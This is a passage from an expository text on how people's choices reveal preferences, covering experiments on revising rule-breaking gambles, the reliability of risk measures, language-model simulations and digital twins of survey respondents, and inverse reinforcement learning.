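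Students may have left some conflicts unresolved because they were tired. They left 31% unresolved at the first opportunity for a given rule and 40% at the last, a difference that could be due to chance. In another version, where declining a rule cost $1 and people therefore had more conflicts to work through, the share left unresolved rose from 33% to 65%.

Some students may also have failed to see the problem. One of the choices was between these two gambles:

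| | Worst prize | Middle prize | Best prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble A | 10% chance of $2 | 5% chance of $16 | 85% chance of $19 |
| Gamble B | 5% chance of $2 | 5% chance of $3 | 90% chance of $19 |

Anyone who compares the prizes column by column will favour A, because $16 is more than $3. But B gives at least as good a chance of winning at least any given amount, and a better chance of winning at least $3 or at least $19. It is hard to think of a reason to want A, yet students changed their choices in only 29% of the conflicts over dominance. Refusing to revise a choice is therefore weak evidence that someone meant it.

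### Regret as a reason to break a rule

People sometimes do have a reason to break these rules. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, give examples in which a person breaks a rule to avoid regret. In this pair of choices, a random number decides which column applies:

| | 20% chance | 30% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice: A | €15 | €15 | €15 |
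| First choice: B | €0 | €24 | €15 |
| Second choice: A | €0 | €0 | €15 |
| Second choice: B | €0 | €24 | €0 |

Both options in the first choice include a 50% chance of €15, which the second choice replaces with nothing (in the first two columns for A and the last for B). Branch independence therefore requires the same answer both times. A also pays 30 cents more on average in each choice. But someone who takes A the first time can miss out on at most €9, when A pays €15 and B would have paid €24. Taking A the second time carries a 30% chance of getting nothing when B would have paid €24. A person who dreads missing out on that much might choose A and then B, and still defend both choices after seeing the rule.

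Regret can even produce circular choices. Suppose that three gambles pay different amounts depending on which of three events occurs, each with a chance of 30% or 40%:

| | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | €24 | €5 | €5 |
| Y | €14 | €14 | €3 |
| Z | €9 | €9 | €9 |

Someone might choose Y over X for fear of getting €5 instead of €14, Z over Y for fear of getting €3 instead of €9, and X over Z for fear of getting €9 instead of €24. Herweg and colleagues report that 21% of the 100 participants in an earlier experiment with similar gambles made choices that followed this cycle.

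A fixed utility function over gambles can't produce this circle, but one over outcomes described in more detail can, if "€5 when I could have had €14" is worse than a plain €5. This redescription can be tested, as can counting the diner's travel. The circle should disappear if people know they will never find out which event occurred, because they couldn't tell what they had missed.

### Counting the deliberate violations

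Herweg and colleagues suspected that the Ohio experiment had made the rules look too attractive by presenting them beside absurd opposites, so they left the opposites out. They also used gambles in which regret could give people a reason to break a rule, and displayed the payments so that participants could see what each option would pay for the same random number. They called each rule a "choice assistant", partly because their German participants might have felt obliged to follow a "rule". When revising, participants saw all their choices related to a rule together, even if they had not wanted the rule or had not broken it.

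The main experiment involved 237 people in Bonn and four rules. On average, 61% wanted each rule, far fewer than in Ohio. Herweg and colleagues classified a violation as a mistake if the person ended up wanting the rule and obeying it, and as intentional if the person ended up rejecting the rule and still breaking it.

In 59% of the 948 combinations of a person and a rule, the person never broke the rule. In 25% the violation was clearly intentional or clearly a mistake, and in 16% it was unclear which. Of the clear cases, about 70% were intentional and 30% were mistakes. Among all combinations with a violation, including the unclear ones, the violation was intentional in about 43%, a mistake in 19% and unclear in 38%.

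People were even harder to classify than individual violations, because someone might correct one violation and defend another. Herweg and colleagues could not classify about 55% of participants. Of the rest, 24% never broke a rule, 24% broke rules only by mistake, and 52% broke at least one rule deliberately and none by mistake. That last group made up less than a quarter of all participants.

The results also varied by rule. The last three columns show the intentional share of the clear violations, first for everyone in the main experiment, then only for those who had wanted the rule at the start, and finally for another 112 people who saw a plainer display:

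| Rule | Wanted it at first | Broke it at least once | Intentional: everyone | Intentional: wanted it at first | Intentional: plainer display |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 83% | 52% | 45% | 13% | No violations |
| Transitivity | 68% | 28% | 73% | 43% | 83% |
| Consistency | 54% | 40% | 75% | 45% | 71% |
| Branch independence | 40% | 40% | 91% | 63% | 87% |

Much of the disagreement with Nielsen and Rehbeck comes from which participants are included. In Ohio, violations could be classified as mistaken or intentional only for people who had wanted to follow the rule. Applying the same restriction in Bonn lowers the intentional share by about 30 percentage points for every rule. As Herweg and colleagues argue, this restriction excludes a rule's most obvious opponents. But without it, someone who had lost interest and left every answer unchanged would look like a principled opponent.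 Only 29% of the intentional violations came with a change of mind about the rule. In the other 71%, the person had declined the rule at the start and never accepted it.

People may also decline a rule without rejecting it, because they want to make their own choices or expect to follow the rule anyway. Nielsen and Rehbeck mention both possibilities, and either would make some of the violations in Bonn look more deliberate than they were.

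The plainer display raises doubts about regret as the explanation. It listed each gamble's payments and probabilities separately, so participants could not see what they would miss if a particular number came up. If people broke the rules on purpose mainly because they feared missing out in this way, the share of violations that were intentional should have fallen sharply. But it hardly changed for the three rules that people still broke.

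Consistency is the most puzzling case because its two questions were identical in the plainer display, so anyone who broke the rule had answered the same question in two ways. Herweg and colleagues classified the violation as intentional when people rejected the rule and left both answers unchanged. Regret can't explain different answers to identical questions, but indifference can. Someone who likes two gambles equally loses nothing by picking a different one each time, and has no reason to change either answer.

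### Easier comparisons or better arguments

One explanation for why people revise their choices is that the experimenter has done the difficult part for them. On this account, they were already trying to follow something like the rule but had not noticed how it applied. The violations of dominance in Bonn fit this well. Consider one pair from the main experiment:

| | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
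|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble C | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Gamble D | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both gambles give a 20% chance of €30, but C gives a 42% chance of €9 and D only 38%. People have to add up D's chances to notice this. When the plainer display added them up and listed the prizes in order of size, none of the 112 participants chose the worse gamble in either of the two dominance questions. They didn't need anyone to recommend the rule at that point. The plainer display also hid the last column, where someone who chose C would miss €30, so it removed a source of regret as well as some arithmetic. Still, judged by the participants' own later choices, more than half of the clear violations of dominance in the main experiment were mistakes, so difficulty must explain a good part of them.

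Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, reduced the difficulty by breaking independence into simpler steps. They asked 596 Cornell students to imagine choosing retirement investments that would determine how much they could spend each year from age 65. The students saw the same investments in several forms, such as a tree with coin-flips at ages 35 and 50, or a list of the final amounts and their chances. If a student's choice changed with the form, the experimenters showed both questions on one screen and asked whether it made sense to choose the same in both or to choose differently. The student could then change either answer, both or neither.

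The 237 students who came back for a second session two to four weeks later revised 46% of their inconsistent pairs of choices. They also saw many consistent pairs and changed only 1.9% of those, so they were not changing answers just because someone had asked them to. By the end of the second session, their inconsistent answers had fallen from 22.4% of the possible cases to 8.4%, and their circular choices from 38.1% to 5.3%.

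Benjamin and colleagues also estimated each student's attitude to risk and how erratically they applied it. The variance of the errors fell by 70% after revision, but there was no sign that students became more or less cautious on average. In the random utility model, the chance error shrank and the average utilities stayed roughly the same, as we would expect if revision mainly saves people effort. However, the estimates of caution were imprecise, and changes in opposite directions would cancel out in the average.

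One inconsistency remained even after students had repeated chances to reconsider. Some chose differently when the screen also showed, greyed out, what could have happened earlier but had not, and seeing both versions together did not make them more consistent. In an earlier summary, Benjamin and colleagues described this exception as related to regret. It may be the best evidence in these experiments that people sometimes care about what might have been, and still do after thinking about it.

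People may also revise their choices because they have been persuaded to. A student told by a researcher that two answers conflict may change one to avoid looking foolish. Kenneth MacCrimmon faced this problem in the 1960s, when he asked business people to choose between gambles like Allais's. According to Mongin, MacCrimmon showed them two written answers, one defending independence and the other defending the choice of a certain prize, and asked which they agreed with and why. He then interviewed each person. More of them moved towards independence during the interviews, but what he meant as clarification might have sounded like advice.

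In 1974, Slovic and Tversky replaced the interview with another round of choices. Their 29 participants read an argument against what they had chosen and then chose again. Few changed their minds, even after reading why their choices broke the rule. The gambles were imaginary and the group was small, but Humphrey and Kruse (2024, 2025) got a similar result with real payments. Many of their participants kept breaking the rule after reading the argument for it, and some who had obeyed it began to break it after reading Allais's argument. People who merely wanted to please the experimenter would have followed whichever argument they read.

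People are probably more willing to follow a rule they have already accepted, because the advice then seems to come from themselves. Nielsen and Rehbeck intended this, but it has a drawback. In a follow-up with 500 people online, they offered independence and its opposite. Three-quarters of participants accepted independence and a quarter accepted the opposite. Then they saw where their choices conflicted with the rule they had accepted:

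| Rule accepted | Changed choices to fit | Gave up the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 31% | 24% | 40% |
| Its opposite | 31% | 22% | 41% |

The results are almost identical. The opposite rule tells people to prefer the worse of two gambles once both come with the same chance of something else, and nobody could reflect and find that they had always wanted this. Those who accepted it tended to understand the instructions less well, so they may not represent everyone. But their revisions show that people will change a choice to fit almost any rule they have agreed to, so it is risky to assume that a single revision corrects a mistake.

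### Correcting a preference or forming one

Revision may also create a preference where there was none. One participant in the online study said that the choices that broke the rule "were the ones that troubled me most to choose", and changed them all to what the rule recommended. If the options seemed nearly equal to this participant, following the rule meant giving up almost nothing, and the revised choices came from the rule rather than from a preference the participant already had.

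The same study measured how well people resisted tempting wrong answers to short puzzles. Of those with below-average scores, 36% changed their choices to fit independence and 17% gave up the rule. Of those with above-average scores, 27% changed their choices and 30% gave up the rule. Low scorers may have changed their choices more often because they had made more errors to correct, or because they were less sure of themselves and deferred more readily. But high scorers were no more likely to change their choices to fit independence than to give it up, which makes it doubtful that everyone would adopt the rule if they could think without effort.

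Even people who accept a rule must decide which choice to change. Savage kept the safe 100 million in the first choice and switched to the safer option in the second, but gambling both times would also have satisfied branch independence. If he already had a utility for each sum and had merely miscalculated, only one of these changes would fit those utilities. If he had no such utilities, he could have made either change, and he settled his attitude to risk by picking one. We can't tell from his final answers whether he already had these utilities.

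Agreeing with a rule also doesn't seem to change how people choose on their own. In Bonn, people who had wanted a rule broke it in 41% of cases, and people who had declined it broke it in 39%. The results in Ohio were similar. A utility function based on revised choices therefore describes what people choose when someone has pointed out the conflict. Someone who revised their choices might well break the rule again a week later, when facing two unfamiliar gambles with nobody to compare the answers.

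## Predicting what the same person will choose later

Researchers can test how well one choice predicts a later one by asking the same people again after a few weeks or years. Much of the evidence is about risk, because long-running surveys have repeatedly asked the same people the same questions about it.

### Asking about risk twice

*A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combined data from 33 such surveys, with 579,114 respondents and 358 measures of how much risk people like to take. Some are questions about attitudes, such as whether a person is generally willing to take risks. Others ask how often people do something risky, such as smoking or drinking. The rest are choice tasks, such as choosing between lotteries or pumping up a simulated balloon. Bagaïni's team estimated each type's reliability,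 which is roughly the correlation between two tests taken so close together that nobody has really changed in between.

| Type of measure | Reliability | Lowest and highest area of life | Correlation with other measures of the same type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude questions | 0.61 | 0.52 (work), 0.66 (recreation) | 0.41 |
| Reported frequency | 0.60 | 0.18 (ethics), 0.91 (smoking) | 0.21 |
| Choice tasks | 0.25 | 0.21 (insurance), 0.33 (investment) | 0.20 |

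If scores follow a bell curve, someone who takes more risks than average in a choice task has only about a 58% chance of being above average again when they repeat it immediately. For an attitude question, the chance is about 71%. Both forecasts become less accurate as the time between tests grows. *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* gives 0.8 as a usual standard for acceptable agreement between two tests a week or two apart, and none of the three types of measure reaches it on average.

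Chance error also limits how closely two different measures can agree. The highest possible correlation is the square root of the product of their reliabilities, which is 0.25 for two typical choice tasks. The actual correlation is 0.20, so choice tasks may all be measuring much the same thing, but with a lot of error. People often do several tasks in one sitting, though, and a passing mood could make their results look more alike. The limit for a choice task and an attitude question is about 0.39, but Bagaïni and colleagues found correlations of around 0.1 or less, and chance error alone can't explain that gap. When people call themselves risk-takers, they seem to mean something other than how they choose between lotteries.

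Combining many measures gives more stable scores. Frey and colleagues (2017) used 39 measures of risk-taking and extracted a general factor, a single score for what they have in common. *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used* reports that when 109 participants repeated the tests six months later, their new general scores correlated with their original ones at 0.85, higher than for any single choice task. Averaging alone would produce some of this improvement. If 17 choice tasks each had a reliability of 0.25 and all measured the same thing, their average would also have a reliability of 0.85.

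A steady score does not necessarily predict behaviour well. The 2026 paper *General risk preference comes up short when predicting risk-taking frequency* used separate questions for how attractive people found risks and how often they took them, since many questionnaires mix the two.

Chater, Johansson and Hall argue in *Human Preferences and Risky Choices* (2012), a collection of short papers, that people have no risk preferences at all. They think people base their choices on what they chose before and how they explained it, so their choices are consistent only across situations that look alike. This fits the gap between lotteries and questionnaires. The correlation of 0.85 is harder to explain this way, unless people answer questionnaires by remembering what they usually say about themselves.

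### Consistent gamblers, inconsistent shoppers

Perhaps some people have a fixed utility function and others don't. If so, people who choose consistently in a laboratory should also do so when they shop. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, tested this with 1,055 regular customers of a supermarket chain in southern China. They had records of each customer's meat and vegetable purchases over two years. They also asked each customer to divide 100 tokens between two accounts 22 times, at different exchange rates. The customers knew that only one account, picked at random, could pay out.

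In an invented example of inconsistent choices, meat costs 40 yuan a kilo and vegetables cost 10 in January. A shopper spends 120 yuan on two kilos of meat and four of vegetables. One kilo of meat and seven of vegetables would have cost only 110, so the shopper seems to prefer the first basket. In February, meat costs 30 and vegetables cost 20, and the same shopper pays 170 yuan for the second basket, although the first would now cost only 140. If more food is always better, no fixed utility function can produce both purchases. The shopper scores about 0.92 on a common consistency index, because the contradiction disappears if we ignore savings of up to about 8%.

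The customers' average score was 0.94 with the tokens and 0.95 with the groceries, but the two scores were uncorrelated. Chen and colleagues also checked whether each person was more consistent than a shuffled version of their own choices. By this test, 77% of the customers came close to maximising some utility function with the tokens, but only 23% did with the groceries. Those who passed with the tokens were no more likely than the others to pass with the groceries.

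Scores did agree somewhat within the laboratory. In a second experiment, 302 customers divided tokens between two accounts, tokens between themselves and a stranger, and money between ham and tomatoes. Correlations between their scores on these tasks ranged from 0.25 to 0.41. Within the supermarket, a customer's consistency in one pair of years correlated at less than 0.2 with their consistency in another.

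Some of the inconsistency in the supermarket may come from the data, because Chen's team had to treat all meat as one product with one average price and couldn't see what customers ate elsewhere. Some may also be reasonable, since customers shifted towards vegetables in spring, when many are freshest, compared with the colder seasons. A fixed utility function can include the season, as the diner's can include travel, provided the same shift appears every spring. Even so, these results give no reason to expect that someone who passes a consistency test with tokens will be easier to predict in the supermarket.

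### How a person's own inconsistency limits a forecast

Suppose someone answers a list of questions, answers them again two weeks later and repeats 80% of their answers. A model that tries to predict the first set of answers gets 68% right. Researchers often report the ratio of the two:

normalised score = model's agreement with the person / person's agreement with themselves = 68 / 80 = 85%

Dividing by test-retest agreement avoids penalising a model for failing to predict answers the person would not repeat. But that agreement, 80% in this example, is not a strict upper limit on accuracy. In the earlier random utility example, someone chose the better option 73% of the time but gave the same answer twice only 61% of the time, so a forecaster who always named the better option would have a normalised score of 120%. If the questions all have two answers and the person wavers equally on each,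 someone who repeats 80% of their answers picks their usual answer about 89% of the time. The best possible forecaster would then get 89% right, and the model's 68% is about 77% of that.

Retest agreement can also overstate how stable people's preferences are, because people may repeat an answer they remember giving. After a long interval, some changed answers will reflect real changes of mind, and a model with up-to-date information might predict them.

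A normalised score also doesn't show how much a forecaster could get right without knowing anything about the person. If the most popular answer to each question matches 60% of this person's answers, a forecaster who always gives it has a normalised score of 75%. The person's own retest is then 20 points more accurate than that forecaster, while the model is only 8 points more accurate.

### Simulating a thousand Americans

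In 2024, a team led by Joon Sung Park at Stanford tried to predict individuals' answers with a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to continue a passage. The latest version of their study, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), uses a much newer model. An automated voice interviewer spent about two hours with each of 1,052 American adults, asking about their lives and opinions. The participants also filled in surveys, played games for money and took part in short experiments, and they repeated everything but the interview two weeks later. The researchers then gave the language model a person's interview transcript, survey answers or both, and asked it to answer other questions as that person would.

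The main test used 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances. The last two columns below are calculated from the accuracy figures.

| Method | Answers matched | Normalised score | Share of the gap between the most common answer and the retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 35% | 44% | – |
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
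| Model given only demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Model given the interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Model given the interview and surveys | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Model also trained on other people's answers | 75.2% | 95% | 79% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

The original simulations used OpenAI's GPT-4o and became known for a normalised score of 85%. The current ones use Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and are about four percentage points more accurate on the same questions. Three of the researchers have since founded a company that develops such simulations.

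The predictions succeed partly because people indirectly answer some of the survey questions during their interviews. Park and colleagues removed survey questions that closely resembled the interviewer's, but the transcripts still contained the answers to about one in ten questions and enough information to infer the answers to about four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student is unlikely to have a boss. When the researchers deleted 80% of each interview, accuracy fell only to 67.1%.

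None of these predictions needed a utility function. An ordinary statistical method matched 72.6% of answers after learning from other participants' answers to the same question. It sorted people with a series of yes-or-no splits based on their demographics and other survey answers.

The results were much weaker for choices than for attitudes. Participants played five games with real money, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, people's second choices differed from their first by 0.21 on average. Predicting the average choice for everyone would have been off by 0.28. The language model was off by 0.27 when it had only demographic facts and by 0.29 when it had the interview and surveys, so hours of information about a person's life and views did not improve its predictions.

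### Digital twins and unfamiliar questions

Other researchers have built digital twins, language models that imitate a particular person based on a long record of that person's earlier answers. One public set, Twin-2K-500, covers more than 2,000 Americans who each answered over 500 questions on topics including personality, abilities and economic preferences. In a first test, the twins had an accuracy of 72% and a normalised score of 88%.

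In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave these twins a harder test. They invited the original people back for 19 new studies, on subjects from luxury goods to hiring by algorithm, and asked the twins the same questions. To measure the accuracy of each answer, they divided the gap between person and twin by the range of the scale and subtracted the result from one. If the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin scores 1 − 1/6, or 0.833.

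| Information about the person | Average accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Model given nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Model given 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Model given over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Using 500 of a person's answers improved accuracy by just over one percentage point compared with using no information about them. The correlation, which measures how well the twins' predictions ranked people from lower to higher answers, improved more, but at 0.20 it was still low. Newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro, did no better overall, so the choice of model was not the main problem.

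The two teams' results conflict less than they seem to. Park's model predicted missing answers about politics, religion and family from other material on much the same subjects, while Peng's twins often had to answer questions unlike anything in their records. A person's past answers seem to be most useful for predicting their answers to similar questions, which is roughly what Chater and colleagues would expect. Park's team also made progress on one of Peng's complaints. When given only demographic facts, their simulations resembled a simulation of nobody in particular more than the actual person. With the interview and surveys, they agreed with the person 73% of the time and with the generic simulation 64% of the time.

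The twins were also too rational. They answered factual questions perfectly when their human counterparts did not, and they missed some effects of context. For example, people often like an option more when the experimenter adds a similar but worse one, but the twins did not. They had a strong tendency to stick with a preselected option in a famous experiment that was probably in the model's training data, but showed no such tendency in a new experiment. Park and colleagues likewise found that their simulations' choices in the games were too close to those that earned the most money, and more information about the person did not help.

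Such a twin does not necessarily show what the same person would choose with effortless calculation. A generous person who gives money to a stranger may have calculated perfectly well, and a twin that keeps the money misrepresents that person's aims.

### Accurate averages and accurate individuals

A forecaster can predict a group's percentages correctly and still be wrong about many of its members. If 60% of people prefer tea and 40% prefer coffee, someone who assigns those answers at random in the same proportions will get the percentages right but predict only about 52% of individuals correctly. Someone who predicts tea for everyone will be right about 60% of individuals but get the percentages badly wrong.

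Park and colleagues report both kinds of accuracy for 132 of the survey questions. The middle column below gives the share of answers that would have to change to match the real distribution.

| Source of the forecast | Error in the group's distribution | Individual answers matched |
|---|---|---|
| The same people two weeks later | 2% | 78.8% |
| The public survey from 2022 | 7% | 56.3% |
| Model given the interview and surveys | 11% | 71.8% |
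| Model given only demographic facts | 24% | 58.6% |

(For individuals, the forecast from the public survey was its most common answer.)

The public survey predicted the group's answers most accurately but individual members' answers least accurately. The simulations also overestimated how much a group reacts to an experiment. Across five experiments, the median effect was 4.9 times as large among the simulated people as among the real ones, even when the simulations used the interview and surveys. In Peng's studies, the twins' average answer differed from the people's average by 0.35 standard deviations, about the error a researcher would expect from asking only ten people. The twins' answers also varied less than people's did in 154 of 164 comparisons.

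Researchers who study only groups don't need personal records. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (November 2026) describes a model that is small enough to run on a laptop and uses no interviews or individual training records. On new questions from surveys it had seen in training, its error was 4.5%, compared with 5.6% for using the national figure. It correctly predicted the direction of differences between groups 84% of the time. Such a model could help a shop decide how much tea to stock, but it can't predict which customers will buy it.

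### Centaur and its smaller successors

The simulations so far mostly relied on models trained on general text. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz and colleagues (2025) instead trained a model, Centaur, on people's choices. They started with a language model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and trained it further on 10.7 million choices that over 60,000 people had made in 160 psychological experiments. They wrote out each participant's session as text, and Centaur had to predict each choice from the instructions and everything that had happened so far. For people who were not in its training data, it predicted choices better than models that psychologists had designed for the particular tasks. It could also predict choices in some new tasks.

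*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) trained 14 smaller models on the same data and measured the probability each model gave to the choice the person then made. The table converts the paper's averages into typical probabilities for eight closely comparable models and for the best model without this training. Experiments differ in how many options they offer, so only figures in the same column are comparable.

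| Model | New people, familiar experiments | New experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Eight models trained on people's choices | 58% to 60% | 36% to 45% |
| Best model without this training | 52% | 42% |

For familiar experiments, Centaur's figure was 59%, and a model with 0.6 billion parameters could match it. The near-tie suggests that these models are close to the limit of what anyone could predict from this material, although the training method may partly explain it. For new experiments, larger models were clearly better, but only three of the 14 beat the best model without the training. Learning how people behave in 160 experiments therefore seems to help much less with predicting their behavior in a new one. Peng and colleagues also built twins on Centaur, which did worse than those built on GPT-4.1.

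Critics suspected that Centaur relied on shortcuts. People often repeat themselves, so a model can predict many choices from the earlier ones without using any information about the options. Two teams found that most of Centaur's accuracy in four experiments survived when they removed the instructions or left only the earlier choices. Oh and Gobet ran a broader test on their own models, replacing the descriptions of options and results with blanks. This removed about 76% of what the models had gained from training and left them worse than chance, so the models did use the descriptions. (Some of the drop may have come from the strangeness of the blanked-out text, which looked unlike anything in training.)

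A different criticism is that predicting behaviour does not explain it. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition, and argues that the same method could fit almost any data with regular patterns, human or not. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) makes this criticism using a task in which people can either plan two steps ahead or repeat whatever choice was rewarded last time. Centaur's simulated choices showed about the same mix of planners and repeaters as people's, but Centaur has no explicit mechanism for planning. Oh and Gobet accept the criticism, and recommend using such models to estimate how predictable behaviour in an experiment is, so that psychologists know how much their own theories have left to explain.

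Oh and Gobet describe three newer models, Be.FM, Socrates and HumanLLM, whose developers added research literature, large surveys and social media to the training data. Rmus and colleagues built a system called GeCCo, in which a language model writes short, readable theories of behaviour as computer code. Some of these theories predicted as well as Centaur or better. A reader can at least check whether such a theory gives each option a fixed number.

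An earlier study that Oh and Gobet discuss suggests what such a check might find. Peterson and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network on about 13,000 choices between gambles. The network learned on its own a utility curve like the one in prospect theory, but the value it gave an outcome also depended on the context. A utility function therefore helped predict the choices, but a fixed one was not enough.

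### Why a good forecast does not need a utility function

Predicting a person's choices is different from representing them with a utility function. One hypothetical person always takes tea over coffee, coffee over juice and juice over tea. A list of these three habits predicts every choice between two of the drinks, although no utility function can represent them. Another has a fixed utility function but likes all three drinks almost equally, so nobody can predict this person's choices much better than by tossing a coin.

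A utility function is useful when a forecaster has to predict choices unlike those already observed. Ten drinks make 45 pairs, and a forecaster who relies only on the person's habits has to observe a choice from each pair. If the person has a fixed utility function, ten numbers are enough to predict the choice in every pair, including pairs that nobody has yet offered. The numbers may also still apply when the person's memory or the effort of choosing changes, while a forecast based on habits can fail badly under those changes.

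In the earlier hidden-snack example, someone treats any forgotten snack as worth −0.5, so they choose a remembered snack worth −0.3 about 60% of the time. A model trained on many such choices will learn this rate and predict well. But if the forgotten snack is really worth 0.5 to them and the experimenter uncovers both snacks, they will choose the remembered one only 17% of the time. The model learned the combined effect of forgetting and liking, because predicting the original choices didn't require separating the two. Similarly, remembered enjoyment predicted which students wanted to repeat a holiday, regardless of any errors in their memories.

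Help with calculation can make a forecast wrong in the same way. In the Bonn experiments, many people chose a clearly worse gamble when they had to add up the chances shown on a display themselves, but nobody did when a simpler display showed the totals. A model trained only on choices from the first display would have predicted mistakes that nobody made with the second.

A model can account for such changes if its training includes them, and one trained on both displays might predict both results. Otherwise, researchers have to work out which part of the behaviour came from what people wanted and which from error. So far, they have mostly tested their simulations on new people and new questions. To find out whether a simulation has captured someone's lasting preferences, they could train it on that person's unaided choices, then give the person a record of past experiences or a tool that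 does the sums, and check whether the simulation still predicts what the person chooses.

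## Working out what people want from imperfect choices

Researchers often can't give someone a better memory or a tool that does the sums, so they have to separate what the person wants from their errors by reasoning from the choices alone. Computer scientists call this problem inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an algorithm starts with a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and searches for behaviour that earns as much reward as possible. In inverse reinforcement learning, the algorithm starts with the behaviour and searches for the reward function, which serves as a utility function.

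The usual method assumes that people choose what is best for them, apart from random slips. Chen and Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, apply it to gambles. They note that people choose consistently about 75% to 85% of the time when they face the same risky choice again, and they treat the inconsistency as error around a steady utility for money. They also assume that utility rises with the sum, more slowly as the sum grows, and never faster than a set limit. Under these assumptions, they prove that the estimated utility curve approaches the true one as a person makes more choices between suitable gambles. But the proof is no evidence that anyone has a steady utility function, because it assumes one. The method would also misdescribe a person who enjoys risk.

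Many errors are also systematic. Someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit makes the same mistake each time, by their own standards. A researcher who assumes that all errors are random would predict this person's behaviour well but wrongly conclude that they would rather smoke than quit.

### Two walks to a vegetarian café

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) built a model that allows for false beliefs and temptation. They model temptation as hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward *d* steps away counts for 1/(1 + *kd*) of its full value, where *k* measures impatience. Someone who discounts like this may take $100 today over $110 tomorrow but prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. When the 30th day comes, they change their mind and take the $100.

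In the main example, people walk through a small grid of streets to find something to eat. Alice takes the shortest route towards a vegetarian café, but it passes a doughnut shop and she goes in. Beth takes a longer route that avoids the doughnut shop, and eats at the café.

Some invented numbers show how both women could have the same tastes. A doughnut is worth 6 when eaten and −5 one step later, and a café meal is worth 2 when eaten and 3 one step later. The doughnut shop is three steps from the start. The café is four steps away by the route that passes it and six by the other route. With a *k* of 1, the discounted values are:

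| Where the person is | Doughnut | Café by the short route | Café by the long route |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| At the door of the doughnut shop | 3.50 | 2.00 | – |

Alice is naive, meaning she expects to keep the ranking she has at the start. She sets out for the café by the short route but gives in at the door of the doughnut shop. Beth is sophisticated. She foresees that the short route would end with her eating a doughnut, worth 0.50, so she takes the long one. With effortless calculation, Alice might therefore foresee giving in, as Beth does, and eat at the café instead, even though her utilities and her impatience had not changed.

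An observer who sees only Alice's walk can draw opposite conclusions about what she wanted. If she did not foresee the temptation, she set out for the café because she preferred it to a doughnut. If she did foresee the temptation, she knew her route would end with a doughnut, so she probably wanted the doughnut.

Evans and colleagues' model considers many possible people, each with their own utilities, beliefs, impatience, foresight and rate of random error. It weighs them with the rule

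P(person given the walk) ∝ P(walk given the person) × P(person)

where ∝ means "is proportional to" and the last term is how plausible such a person was beforehand. If Alice is naive, she must value the café more than the doughnut shop, but not so much more that she could have resisted. If the observer learns that a noodle shop on Beth's route was closed, another explanation becomes possible, which is that she wanted noodles and didn't know.

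The model can also infer that a person prefers the place they visit less often. After a walker went to a doughnut shop on two walks and took the long route to a café on a third, the model gave a probability of 0.59 that the walker preferred the café. A model that didn't account for temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts and could explain the long route only as a random slip.

Evans and colleagues then showed the same three walks to 50 people, and 54% thought that the walker preferred the café. That is close to the model's 0.59, but about 27 people out of 50 could easily choose the café if everyone guessed. The other comparisons are more convincing. A group of 120 people, who had already seen the walker go to the café twice, rated temptation as the best explanation of both Alice's and Beth's walks. Another 71 people, who knew nothing about the walker's tastes or knowledge, wrote their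 own explanations. For each walk, the three most common kinds of explanation were also the three the model rated highest, with false beliefs and simple preferences ahead of temptation.

These results suggest that the model infers walkers' preferences roughly as people do. They don't show that either infers them correctly, because the walkers were imaginary and had no real preferences to check against. Evans and colleagues themselves want a better standard than human judgement.

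Their model also leaves out forgetting, which may be harder to handle. An observer who watches people choose between hidden snacks can estimate the low default value they give a snack they have forgotten, but learns nothing about how much they like that snack.

Newer methods cover more kinds of error. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, estimate utilities together with discounting, a chance of looking only one step ahead, a habit of repeating the last action and occasional lapses. The decision-makers were language models, not people, playing three games about shared resources. Allowing for these errors improved predictions of new choices, and a model fitted to one game helped predict choices in the others. But a model can predict choices well even when it mistakes errors for preferences or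 preferences for errors.

### Opposite wants behind the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can never settle this division. They describe a person as a pair, made up of a reward function and a planner. The planner is whatever turns the reward function into behaviour, including all the person's biases and oversights. An observer sees only the result, and many different pairs can produce it. Alice's walk, for example, fits all of these:

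| Planner | Reward function | Was the doughnut a mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| Naive about temptation | The café is better than the doughnut shop | Yes |
| Perfectly rational | 1 for whatever Alice does, 0 for anything else | No |
| Perfectly perverse, always taking the worst action | −1 for whatever Alice does, 0 for anything else | Yes, and so was every step before it |
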